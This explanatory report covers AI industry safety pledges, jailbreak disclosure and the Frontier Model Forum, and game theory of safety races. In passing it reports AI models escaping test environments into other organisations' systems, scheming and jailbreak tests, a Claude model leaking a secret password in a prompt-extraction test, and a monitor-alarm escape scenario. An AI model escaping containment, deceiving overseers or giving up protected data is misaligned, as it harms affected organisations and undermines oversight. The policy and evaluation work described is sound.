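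The Forum wants to keep information exchanges separate from reporting duties. It argues that companies would share less if joining an exchange exposed them to new reporting duties. It also objects to deadlines that assume a company has already found the root cause of an incident, since those would lead to hasty and unreliable reports.

These are reasonable points, but they come from an organisation whose members would have to file the reports. Too strict a separation could leave six companies aware of a serious incident that no regulator had heard about. A legislature could avoid this by requiring companies to report serious incidents whether or not they had told their competitors. Telling competitors would then create no extra obligation.

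### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on models the other had already released, and both published their findings. They relaxed some safeguards outside the models, such as filters, that would have interfered with the tests.

OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in four areas, and compared them with four of its own models:

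| What OpenAI tested | How the Claude models did |
|---|---|
| Following the developer's instructions when a user's messages conflict with them | Best of all the models, slightly ahead of OpenAI's o3 |
| Resisting jailbreaks | Less well than o3 and o4-mini |
| Avoiding made-up facts | Refused as many as 70% of questions, but had low accuracy on those they answered |
| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people in pursuit of a goal | Sonnet 4 among the best, along with o3; Opus 4 did worse with reasoning switched on |

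The examples OpenAI published are often more informative than the scores. In one, Opus 4 had to keep a password secret while a user demanded that it repeat its instructions. The model recognised the trick in its reasoning and decided not to fall for it, but then told the user that the message didn't match the password and quoted the password in full.

Anthropic's tests of OpenAI's models included whether they would cooperate with misuse and whether they were sycophantic, meaning too quick to agree with or flatter the user. Some scenarios were less conventional, including a set on whistleblowing. VentureBeat reported that general chat models such as GPT-4.1 were susceptible to misuse, while both companies' reasoning models resisted it better. OpenAI acknowledged that Anthropic had found room for improvement in several areas, and said that GPT-5, released that August, was already better on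 misuse and sycophancy.

The results don't support a ranking of the two companies. Some of OpenAI's test conversations came from red-teamers who had been probing OpenAI's own models, so those tests could miss weaknesses specific to Claude. In one set of jailbreak tests, Claude performed about as well as o3 once OpenAI allowed for mistakes by its automated grader. OpenAI also warned that the scenarios were deliberately difficult, so the failure rates are a poor guide to how often a model misbehaves in ordinary use.

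The exercise went further than an exchange of warnings because each company let a competitor look for problems that the company itself had not chosen to disclose. It was still limited, because OpenAI reached the Claude models through the same kind of public interface that customers use, and neither company tested the other's unreleased models, where an early warning would have been most useful. Poor commercial relations evidently did not prevent the exercise. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* notes that Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools the same month, over an alleged breach of its terms of service.

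### The case for secrecy, and its costs

The published cross-tests showed which models failed and how, but the Forum gives no comparable account of its own exchange. Its updates omit how many warnings members have sent, whether all six contribute, and how long recipients take to fix flaws. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether the agreement is preventing serious attacks every month or members are sending one another little that they didn't already know.

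Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, ask for figures on how much members use the channel. Both work at organisations that do AI safety research and have reported jailbreaks to developers. They write that a researcher who reports a jailbreak through OpenAI's or Anthropic's reward programme for CBRN risks must sign a confidentiality agreement, which may prevent the researcher from warning other developers whose models have the same flaw. The company that receives the report could pass it on through the Forum, but the researcher cannot find out whether it did.

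Developers outside the Forum may get no warning of threats. In October 2025, Barton-Cooper sent SpaceXAI, then called xAI, a jailbreak that had produced step-by-step guidance on making a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. SpaceXAI isn't a Forum member. A company that handles reports this badly probably needs outside warnings more than most, yet the Forum's admission conditions favour companies that already have good safety processes. A careless recipient could leak a working jailbreak, though, so there is reason for caution. In February 2026 the Forum planned to pilot sharing with other frontier developers, and in May it was still working on the expansion.

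Other coalitions don't obviously close the gap. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were absent from the Open Secure AI Alliance at its launch (Uko, 2026, *OpenAI, Google, and Anthropic absent from Nvidia-led Open Secure AI Alliance*).

The Forum replies that companies share only because they trust the channel, and that sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear a penalty, a lawsuit or a competitive disadvantage. Barton-Cooper and Gleave themselves offer some support for this, citing legal scholars who warned that developers may avoid documenting their models' risks because the record could later help someone prove negligence. A company with that worry would be unlikely to write a candid warning if it expected the public to read it. Some material, such as a jailbreak that still works, should stay secret regardless of legal risk.

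This is a strong reason to keep the warnings themselves confidential, but a much weaker reason to withhold totals. The Forum could publish how many serious jailbreaks members shared in a year and how long recipients typically took to fix them, without describing any jailbreak or naming any company. With only six members, it would have to combine the figures carefully so that nobody could work out whose model was slowest to improve. A count alone could also encourage members to send trivial warnings, which Meserole wants to avoid, so the time taken to fix serious flaws would be the better measure. The new rating scale could help define "serious".

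Barton-Cooper and Gleave would go further and create an independent clearinghouse. It would accept jailbreaks from any researcher, grade them, notify every affected developer at once, and allow publication after developers have had a limited time to fix them. CERT/CC, a US coordination centre, has done similar work for ordinary software flaws since 1988. In July 2026, university researchers released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports about AI systems into CERT/CC's process. A clearinghouse could reach developers that the Forum doesn't, and its statistics wouldn't depend on the companies' own accounts. But it would mostly handle what outsiders discover. When a developer finds a dangerous capability in its own unreleased model, competitors will learn of it only if the developer tells them.

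## How a shared commitment is drafted and signed

The members of the Frontier Model Forum spent about a year working out how to pass warnings to one another, and they keep the resulting agreement private. A public pledge can take much less time. In September 2026, a conversation at a state dinner led to a safety accord that six companies signed about a week later.

Pledges tend to go through the same steps in the same order. An event makes a joint promise attractive, a convener invites the companies, and someone writes a draft. The parties bargain over which models the pledge covers and how firm its promises are, then settle who signs. Afterwards, someone has to follow up. Five pledges show how much these steps can vary: the 2023 White House commitments, the Seoul commitments of May 2024, the September 2026 accord, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security of November 2026, and the Dumfries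 House Principles, published on 4 December 2026. Companies bargain in private, so outsiders often have to infer the points of dispute from the final wording.

### What sets a pledge in motion

A commercial boom in generative AI prompted the 2023 commitments. Investors were putting large sums into tools that write human-like text and make new images, and people worried that these tools would deceive them and spread disinformation, according to AllSides' *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and other tech firms agree to AI safeguards* (2023). That May, President Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies then asked for another meeting, on cybersecurity threats, which the White House hosted. ETO AGORA's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies*, an archive copy of the July announcement, includes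 both meetings. The companies were therefore helping to set the agenda two months before they signed the commitments.

The Seoul commitments had no comparable trigger. Britain had held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and it co-hosted the next with South Korea six months later. The British government published the companies' promises on 21 May 2024 as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). A summit date works as a deadline because the hosts want something to announce, and a company that is still arguing will be left out of it.

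The September 2026 accord followed a run of incidents in which AI models got out of their test environments and into other organisations' systems. Stan (2026), in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, recounts a Semafor report that the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, and Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for the Chinese president, Xi Jinping. President Trump was already due to host technology executives for lunch the following week, which gave the accord a convener and an occasion.

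French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the Paris Call meeting on 9 November 2026, the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum, an annual conference on international cooperation. Around 50 people joined by video, including the chief executives of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*. King Charles had started the Dumfries House process in September by inviting AI leaders to his foundation's headquarters in Scotland. He asked them to consider whether they could jointly champion a set of principles, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). Civil society and government also sent representatives, according to D'Cruz (2026) in *The Dumfries House Principles on Artificial Intelligence published*.

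These conveners had very different powers over the companies they invited. In September 2023 the Biden administration called its commitments "an important bridge to government action" and was already preparing an executive order, so a company that didn't join could expect firmer government action later. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that three years later Vice President JD Vance used the accord to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Macron could offer companies a public appearance alongside other heads of government. The king can't regulate anyone, and James Arroyo, Ditchley's director, credited the gathering to the king's "unique convening power".

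### Who holds the pen

Whoever writes the first draft chooses the text that everyone else has to respond to. The accord is the only one of the five whose draft journalists have traced to a person. After the dinner, Zuckerberg discussed possible principles with Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, and circulated a draft before the lunch. Huang gathered support among the guests. Politico confirmed the account with five people familiar with the meeting, who described Zuckerberg as the accord's chief architect. Two of them said that Huang and administration officials had helped shape the text. Meta declined to comment to Politico.

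All of this comes from unnamed sources, though two news organisations separately reported the same story. If it is right, one of the signatories had largely written the text that the president presented as a White House accord. It isn't clear which lines Huang or the officials changed, or whether the other four companies added or removed anything. With so little time between the dinner and the lunch, they can't have negotiated for long.

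LaCasse writes in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that Ditchley, a non-profit foundation that organises conferences on relations between Britain and the United States, drafted the Dumfries House Principles over about two months of negotiation. Ditchley says only that it facilitated confidential discussions from which the principles "evolved". Ditchley sells no AI, so it has less reason than Meta or Nvidia to protect a particular product, but it still needs the companies to keep taking part. The king spoke of "robust debate, and on occasion, disagreement". Because the talks were confidential, outsiders can't tell who disagreed about what, or whether the participants dropped stronger versions of any principle.

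For the other three pledges, the convener published the text, but it is unclear who drafted it. The White House announced that it had "secured" the 2023 commitments and had consulted 20 other governments while developing them. This suggests that officials controlled the document, but it doesn't show who proposed each promise. The British and South Korean governments hosted the Seoul summit, but it is also unclear how much of the wording came from them and how much from the companies.

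The French presidency posted the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026) on the evening of the meeting. The text attributes its areas of consensus to "today's discussions", but officials and companies had almost certainly agreed most of it beforehand, because a detailed declaration that heads of government and chief executives are willing to sign can't be drafted in an afternoon video call.

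### Which models a pledge covers

A promise to test models means little until the parties agree which models it covers. The July 2023 White House text applied its model-specific promises only to models more powerful than the industry's frontier. The version for the companies that joined in September instead applied them to models more powerful than the most advanced model the signing company had produced.

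Suppose the best model on the market scores 80 on some overall measure of capability, and a software company whose best model scores 50 builds one that scores 65. Under the July wording, the company has no obligations for this model, because it is still behind the industry's frontier. Under the September wording, the company must do the promised testing, because the model beats its previous best.

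The change mattered a great deal for the September signatories, such as Salesforce and IBM, which could have signed the July text and then released models for years without it covering any of them. It made little difference to a leading company, whose best model was more or less the frontier. Neither version covers a new model that is smaller and cheaper than the company's current flagship. That gap is easier to defend because a weaker model usually adds less danger, though a cheap model can also reach many more people.

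In its public announcement of the September round, the White House said the companies would test "their AI systems before their release" and did not mention any limit. The scope clause was in the text of the commitments, which fewer people would read.

The Seoul commitments apply to frontier AI, defined as highly capable general-purpose models or systems that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones. This definition has the same weakness as the July text, because a developer slightly behind the leaders can argue that its models aren't covered. In practice, the commitment to publish a safety framework matters more than the definition, because a company that has published one can hardly claim to have no frontier models.

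The Paris Call's most specific promises apply to "developers of frontier models", but the companies that signed include Synthesia, which makes videos with AI presenters; Black Forest Labs, which is best known for image generators; and Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models. Nobody has explained whether those companies took on the developers' duties or just endorsed the declaration in general.

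### Thresholds in Seoul and layers in Washington

The eight promises of 2023 were a list of good practices, and a company could follow all of them and still release a dangerous model. The Seoul commitments were meant to address this by linking what a company finds to what it does next.

The Seoul text groups its promises under three outcomes. Companies should identify, assess and manage the risks of their frontier models. They should be accountable for developing and deploying those models safely. And they should be open enough about their approach that outsiders, including governments, can see what they are doing.

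The key risk management mechanism is a set of thresholds. Each company sets the levels of severe risk that it would consider intolerable unless it could reduce them. It assesses its models against these thresholds before and during training and before release. If a model exceeds a threshold, the company applies safeguards to bring the risk back down. The company promises not to develop or deploy a model if no safeguards can keep its risk below the threshold.

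That is the strongest promise in any of the five texts, since it could in principle force a company to give up its next product. But each company chooses its own thresholds. Companies are supposed to take advice from trusted parties, including their home governments where appropriate, and to explain how they reached their decision, but the text sets no common minimum. A company that sets its threshold high enough can keep the promise without ever holding anything back, and two companies with equally dangerous models could reach opposite decisions while both complying.

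The September 2026 accord took a different approach, and concentrated on who checks whom. Mascellino describes four layers that companies training and deploying frontier models should put in place:

| Layer | What it involves |
|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitoring a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and making sure models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways |
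| Internal checking team | Checking that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that the company fixes the problems they reveal |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assessing independently whether the controls work |
| Independent board committee | Overseeing the work, receiving reports from the control teams and both sets of auditors, and making sure the company fixes what they find |

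Suppose a developer is testing a coding agent in a sealed environment. As one of its internal controls, the developer installs a monitor that raises an alarm if the agent tries to reach the internet. The checking team stages a harmless escape attempt and finds that the alarm goes off but nobody is watching it at night. The team reports the gap and makes sure someone fixes it. The external auditor later repeats the exercise without relying on the team's word. If there is still nobody watching at night, the board committee hears about it from the auditor, not only from managers who might prefer to keep it quiet.

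Large companies organise their financial reporting similarly, with controls, internal auditors, an outside audit firm and an audit committee. The design is sensible because it assumes that any one layer may fail. The accord's weakness is that it has nothing like the Seoul threshold. Even if an auditor confirmed that a company's monitoring worked perfectly, and the monitoring showed that a model was extremely dangerous, the accord would not require the company to stop. Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI had signed the Seoul commitments in May 2024, and Nvidia joined later, so all six signatories had already promised to stop in some circumstances, but the accord doesn't mention that promise.

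### How firm the verbs are

Bargaining also shows in the choice of verbs. In the second round of the 2023 commitments, companies committed to testing their systems before release, and an outsider has some chance of catching a company that doesn't. They also committed to "prioritizing research" on societal risks, but it would be very hard to prove that a company had failed to do so.

The Paris Call, which the Dutch government published in full on Government.nl as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), uses an unusually wide range of verbs. Frontier developers "commit" to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to put in place fail-safe mechanisms that can shut down a model, including during training and internal use. They only "acknowledge" the risk that people will strip safeguards out of models, and "recognize" the importance of continuous risk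 management, monitoring and red-teaming.

Qualifiers weaken some of the firmer promises. Developers will support evaluation by qualified outsiders, but only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and only "as appropriate" and consistent with their existing arrangements. A developer that already allows outside evaluation can sign without changing anything, and one that doesn't can argue that its existing arrangements never included any.

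Some of the qualifiers are better justified. The shutdown promise covers only operations within a developer's control, and a developer cannot shut down a copy of its model that someone else has downloaded. Mistral AI and Black Forest Labs, which both signed, release models with open weights. The passage on stripping out safeguards mentions abliteration, a way of editing a model's weights so that it no longer refuses harmful requests, but also mentions the benefits of open-weight development. Those companies probably would not have signed a flat promise to prevent this practice, because they have no way to keep it.

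Policy makers, researchers and developers all committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems, but the detailed wording is weaker. On serious incidents, the parties only "recognize the value" of strengthening existing reporting arrangements and of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help. Governments made a more specific promise to offer confidential channels through which employees and others can report systemic risks without retaliation.

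One sentence in the Paris Call goes further than anything in the accord by committing signatories to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise, under those authorities' oversight. Taken literally, this would have companies accept government supervision. However, companies have no standards to comply with where a government has set none, and the text does not specify which country's authority is competent for which company. Several of the largest companies that signed are American, but the United States did not sign.

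### Who signs and who stays away

The first seven signatories in 2023 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability followed in September, and Apple in July 2024. The administration began with a small group of prominent developers and used their signatures to recruit the rest. Elon Musk's xAI, announced the same month as the first signing, never joined, and neither did any Chinese company.

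The signatories at Seoul were a more international group. Besides IBM, Inflection, xAI and the large American developers, the original 16 included Mistral AI from France, Cohere from Canada, Naver and Samsung from South Korea, G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates, and Zhipu AI from China. 01.AI, Magic, MiniMax and Nvidia had joined them by 7 February 2025, when the British government updated the list. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's most important developers, did not sign.

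The signers of the accord were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Zuckerberg, OpenAI president Greg Brockman, Musk for xAI, and Huang. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was giving the keynote at the company's developer conference that day. Trump posted the text online as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Duball uses its other name, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

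Microsoft and Amazon reportedly didn't sign, although Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, and Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, were at the lunch. It isn't clear why, or whether anyone asked them to. Both companies had signed the 2023 and Seoul commitments, and Microsoft signed the Paris Call six weeks later, so Microsoft wasn't opposed to pledges in general. Zuckerberg described the text as one that "the whole industry could come to", which suggests that other companies could still sign.

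Counts of the Paris Call's signatories differ. The Dutch government lists nine countries (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Synthesia). Stanciuc counts six countries, leaving out Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and ten companies, adding Sakana AI. The Dutch list deserves more weight because it comes from a signatory, but Sakana AI's status remains uncertain.

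Google, Meta, China and the United States did not sign in Paris. The United States joined the discussions through Scott Bessent, its Treasury secretary, but chose not to sign the text. Google and Meta had both signed Trump's accord in September, and it isn't clear why they declined in November. The Paris text cites the Seoul commitments and several other international efforts as groundwork, but leaves out Trump's accord.

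It is uncertain whether anyone signed the Dumfries House Principles. LaCasse, citing the BBC, lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI among the signatories. Ditchley's announcement describes participants from those companies and Amazon as contributors to the principles' development. The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026) likewise describes the guidelines as "developed with" the companies. A company can help write a text without promising to follow it, so for now it is safer to call the companies contributors. Ditchley also refers to "other major technology companies" without naming them, so its announcement does not establish that Meta or xAI stayed away.

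Only Anthropic and OpenAI took part in all five. They are also the two developers that have recently argued most publicly about how governments should regulate AI.

### Following up, and the accord's dates

Follow-up usually depends on whether the text gave someone a task with a deadline. Under the Seoul commitments, companies were to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. The 2023 commitments had no such deadline. The Paris Call commits its signatories to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format, but it sets no date either. Ditchley has promised to keep supporting international work on AI but has announced no procedure for checking whether companies follow the principles.

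The accord also had no timeline when the companies signed it, but within a week the administration had created a body that could set one. Carter (2026) reported in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Trump had announced a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and Bessent as members. On 15 October the task force adopted its charter, which began a 120-day period for working out how the government should handle AI's rapid development. According to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, the task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and the control and accountability of models.

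On 3 December task force officials and the six signatories agreed at a meeting on the dates listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee that will review its compliance. The White House statement names SpaceX, while reports of the signing named xAI, because SpaceX now owns Musk's AI business.

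The dates are voluntary, although reports differ on this. LaCasse calls them "binding deadlines" and cites Semafor, but Semafor's own wording, which Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reproduces, was "official deadlines" under a "nonbinding accord". Stan also describes the pledges as voluntary, and LaCasse says nobody knows what would happen to a company that missed a date. A government's announcement can make a deadline official without creating a legal duty to meet it.

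The deadlines are also weaker than they first appear. A company has to hire its auditor by the end of December, but the audit itself has no deadline, so a signed contract would be enough. The January deadline for controls covers internal standards, which each company writes for itself. According to the White House wording in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies "will aim to" have the board committee meet by 31 January, so a company whose committee first meets in March could still claim to have aimed for January.

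The dates are still an improvement on September. An outsider can ask on 1 January which auditor each company has hired, and a refusal to answer would be informative. The task force's 120 days end in mid-February, so it will still be working on 1 January.

### Critics and defenders

The accord's signatories mostly defended it as a beginning. Zuckerberg told reporters it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Huang argued that innovation and safety don't conflict, and said developers were "moving together as one". Amodei was more guarded, repeating that AI carries "very real risks" and that how to address them is still under discussion.

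The best argument for the shared commitment is its speed. Congress was at an impasse, and Johnson said that rapid technical change had made the House's earlier AI proposals obsolete. A one-page text that took about a week can at least get auditors working while legislators argue. A company that has hired an auditor and formed a board committee would also find it awkward to drop them later.

Trump's own defence was less convincing. He called the document a kind of constitution, praised the companies' "self-policing", and said it was very hard for anyone to come in and "get into these models" because they are so complex. If outsiders can't examine the models, the accord's external auditors will achieve little.

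Alex Pascal, the executive director of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society at Harvard, rejects this approach. He told NPR that only robust legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers can reduce AI's harms to Americans, as Duball reports. He argues that developers make unsafe decisions because they are racing one another, and that the public bears the harm. A company may learn more about its risks from voluntary auditing, but it would still gain from releasing a model first, and others would still be harmed if the model went wrong.

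Pascal is right that nothing in the accord changes who pays. His "only" is harder to accept, because an engineer who finds a broken alarm will often fix it without the threat of a lawsuit. The four layers could catch careless mistakes but do very little about deliberate risk-taking.

In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026), an analyst at the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, calls the framework "in many ways a positive step" and sees a path towards a self-regulatory standard for frontier AI. Londono supports the method but warns that other questions about governing frontier AI remain unanswered.

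The French safety organisation CeSIA complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The text supports this criticism, since it sets no penalties or dates, and Stanciuc notes that the signatories agreed no shared limits on risk. Macron presented the result as commitments from everyone on independent evaluation, incident alerts and developers' responsibility. He has a point about the content, because a promise to be able to shut a model down during training is more concrete than most of what companies had signed before. LawZero, the safety research organisation founded by Yoshua Bengio, also supported the declaration, though an organisation can support it and still want it to be stronger.

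Reactions to the Dumfries House Principles have been milder, partly because Ditchley never presented them as regulation. George Osborne, who heads OpenAI's work with governments, welcomed them and said that safety should set "the pace of progress". Sir John Lazar, the president of the Royal Academy of Engineering, also welcomed them, but wanted engineers to put them into practice by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life, from design to decommissioning. LaCasse considers it unclear whether the principles bind anyone. There is no published list of signatories, so a critic would struggle to identify which company had broken them.

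### The five pledges compared

| Pledge | Convener | Who held the pen | Who signed | Notable absences | Follow-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 White House commitments | Biden administration | Unclear; the White House published the text and consulted 20 governments | 7 companies, then 8, then Apple | xAI; all Chinese developers | No dates; companies intended them to last until regulation |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | British and South Korean governments | Unclear; the British government published the text | 16 companies, then 4 more | DeepSeek, Alibaba | Safety frameworks due by February 2025 |
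| September 2026 accord | Trump administration | Reportedly Zuckerberg, with help from Huang and officials | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | Microsoft and Amazon, reportedly | Task force; voluntary dates of 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | President Macron | Unclear; the French presidency published the text | 9 countries and 9 companies on the Dutch list; press count differs | United States, China, Google, Meta | Common evaluation framework, no date |
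| Dumfries House Principles, December 2026 | King Charles, with the Ditchley Foundation | Reportedly the Ditchley Foundation | Unclear; Ditchley names contributors, the BBC signatories | Unclear, since Ditchley names only some participants | No checking procedure announced |

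## Why rival developers join a safety agreement and why they may break it

By 31 December 2026, each company that signed the September 2026 accord should have hired an outside auditor. A strict auditor may find faults that take months to fix, and meanwhile a rival with a lenient auditor can release its next model. All six companies might prefer that everyone use a strict auditor, but each has a reason to choose a lenient one.

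This is a collective action problem, in which the members of a group would all do better if everyone cooperated, but each expects to gain by not cooperating. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield applied the idea to AI companies in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), when all three worked at OpenAI.

### How competition can wear down safety

Their argument has five premises:

1. Careful development costs time and money. A company that tests a model thoroughly, or delays it, gives up resources that could have made it more capable or got it to market sooner.
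2. Being early pays. The first company to market can win customers who then find it hard to switch, and gets first pick of scarce chips, data and researchers.
3. Customers, courts and regulators don't fully repay the cost of care. Buyers can't easily judge how safe a model is, and many of the people it could harm never bought it.
4. Rivals respond to one another. When one company speeds up by spending less on safety, the others can expect to fall behind, so they have a reason to spend less too.
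5. The companies would rather all be careful. If everyone cuts safety equally, each keeps roughly the same place in the race but ends up with a riskier product.

If all these conditions hold, each company spends less on safety than it would like, because it expects the others to do the same. Companies that didn't mind building riskier systems would still endanger the public, but they would have no reason to solve the problem among themselves.

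The claim that companies benefit from being early is the easiest to doubt. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that latecomers often do better, since they can learn from the leader's research and see what customers want. They describe their analysis as one of the more pessimistic scenarios. To study something like the worst case, they also assume that companies care only about profit, though they don't believe this is true.

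They also raise the objection that drug companies gain from reaching the market early, yet don't race to the bottom on safety. They think the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and customers have made failure expensive in established industries. If so, a race to the bottom isn't inevitable in fast-moving technology, and governments and customers can discourage one by making unsafe releases more expensive.

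### A game with two companies

Suppose two developers each choose between testing carefully and cutting corners. The invented numbers below show what one developer earns from each combination of choices.

| | Rival is careful | Rival cuts corners |
|---|---|---|
| Company is careful | 6 | 1 |
| Company cuts corners | 8 | 4 |

If the rival is careful, the company earns 8 by cutting corners and 6 by being careful. If the rival cuts corners, the company earns 4 by doing the same and only 1 by being careful. The company therefore earns more by cutting corners whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both cut corners and earn 4 each, although each would earn 6 if both were careful.

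A joint promise to be careful doesn't help if companies can break it without penalty, even if they trust each other. Let p be the probability that a company's rival will be careful. By the test that Askell and colleagues use, care is rational only if its expected payoff, 6p + 1(1 − p), is greater than the expected payoff from carelessness, 8p + 4(1 − p). No probability makes that true. Even a company that is certain its rival will be careful gets 8 by being careless and only 6 by being careful.

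Askell and colleagues list five factors that would make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to a part of this game. High trust means a higher p. Shared upside raises the 6 that companies earn when both are careful, for instance because customers pay more for safe products. Low exposure raises the 1 that a careful company earns when its rival cheats. Low advantage lowers the 8 that a cheat earns, and shared downside lowers the 4 that both earn when neither is careful. Fines and liability can lower both the 8 and the 4.

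In this game, both companies could cooperate on safety by testing carefully and still compete for customers on price and model quality. Whether competition law would let them agree to slow down is a separate question.

### When one company's accident hurts both

The basic game leaves out accidents. Suppose each company that cuts corners imposes an expected loss, L, on both itself and its rival, perhaps because an accident would make customers lose confidence in AI generally. If the chance of an accident is 5% and it would cost each company 50, L is 2.5.

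| Outcome for the company | Earnings | Earnings if L = 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Both are careful | 6 | 6 |
| It cuts corners, rival is careful | 8 − L | 5.5 |
| It is careful, rival cuts corners | 1 − L | −1.5 |
| Both cut corners | 4 − 2L | −1 |

If its rival is careful, a company now does better by being careful too when 6 is more than 8 − L, which means L must exceed 2. If its rival cuts corners, the company does better by being careful when 1 − L is more than 4 − 2L, so L must exceed 3. When L is below 2, the companies are still in the original trap, and when it is above 3, being careful is always the better choice.

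When L is between 2 and 3, it is stable for both companies to be careful or for both to cut corners, because neither gains by switching alone. Being careful is the better choice for a company when p, the probability that its rival will be careful, is greater than 3 − L. With L at 2.5, a company should be careful if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to do the same. With L at 2.1, it would have to be more than 90% sure. In this range, a joint promise can help even without penalties, because it gives each company a reason to expect the other to be careful.

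A smaller danger can make matters worse. If L is 1, each company still earns more by cutting corners, whatever its rival does, but if both cut corners they earn only 2 each.

L also includes only the companies' own losses. If victims couldn't recover their losses and customers kept buying, an accident could do enormous harm to the public while L stayed below 2. Frightening evidence about AI therefore won't necessarily make companies careful, because they also have to expect to bear enough of the damage themselves.

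### How large a penalty would have to be

Suppose L is zero again and an inspector catches a company cutting corners one time in four. The company pays a penalty, F, when caught, so it loses F/4 on average each time it cuts corners.

If its rival complies, the company gets 6 by complying and 8 − F/4 by cutting corners, so the penalty F must exceed 8 to deter it. If its rival cuts corners, the company gets 1 by complying and 4 − F/4 by cutting corners, so F must exceed 12. A penalty of 10 would therefore keep both companies complying if they already were, but wouldn't make them return to compliance once both had started cutting corners.

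Even the lower figure, 8, is severe because it equals everything the cheat earned. Better detection reduces the penalty needed. If an inspector caught half of all violations, penalties would need to exceed only 4 and 6, so an auditor with good access to a developer's models could deter cheating as much as doubling the fine. Accident losses also lower the thresholds, which fall to 4 and 8 when L is 1 and the chance of detection is again one in four.

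### What the game leaves out

Real agreements usually have more than two parties. Suppose each of the accord's six signatories has a 90% chance of keeping its word, independently of the others. The chance that all five of a signatory's rivals keep theirs is then only 59%. New entrants make cooperation harder still, because a developer that never signed can cut corners on safety without breaking a promise. If precautions slow the signatories down, newcomers can also catch up more easily.

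Nobody knows the true value of L, so companies may disagree about it. Suppose one company thinks L is 3.5 and its rival thinks it is 1.5. Whatever happens, the first company will be careful and the second will cut corners. The careful company then falls behind and is still exposed to its rival's accidents. Askell and colleagues likewise expect companies to cooperate less when they see the risks differently.

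Companies have more reason to cooperate when the game is repeated. In the basic game, a company that cheats a careful rival gains 2 once. If the rival then cuts corners in every later round, the company loses 2 each time compared with continued cooperation. It therefore does at least as well by cooperating if it gives each round at least half the weight of the one before. But the rival has to notice the cheating, and Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once. A company that expects its next model to put it far ahead has less reason to worry about retaliation.

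Companies can also be more or less careful, which makes cheating hard to identify. A company might reduce its testing from eight weeks to six because its tools have improved, and a rival might mistake this for cheating and cut its own testing to four. Askell and colleagues note that unclear agreements give rivals no definite violation to respond to, and that a company can underinvest in safety without meaning to. Some forgiveness is therefore sensible, though it also gives a deliberate cheat more time.

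### Promises that depend on competitors

A company can try to get out of the trap by promising to be careful only if its rival is. Suppose that in the basic game the company can see the rival's choice before making its own. If it keeps its promise, the rival will earn 6 by being careful and 4 by cutting corners, so the rival has a reason to be careful. But once the rival has committed itself, the company could earn 8 by breaking the promise. The promise therefore works only if the rival believes the company will keep it.

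In an early promise of this kind, OpenAI said in 2018 that it would stop competing with and start helping any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI did.

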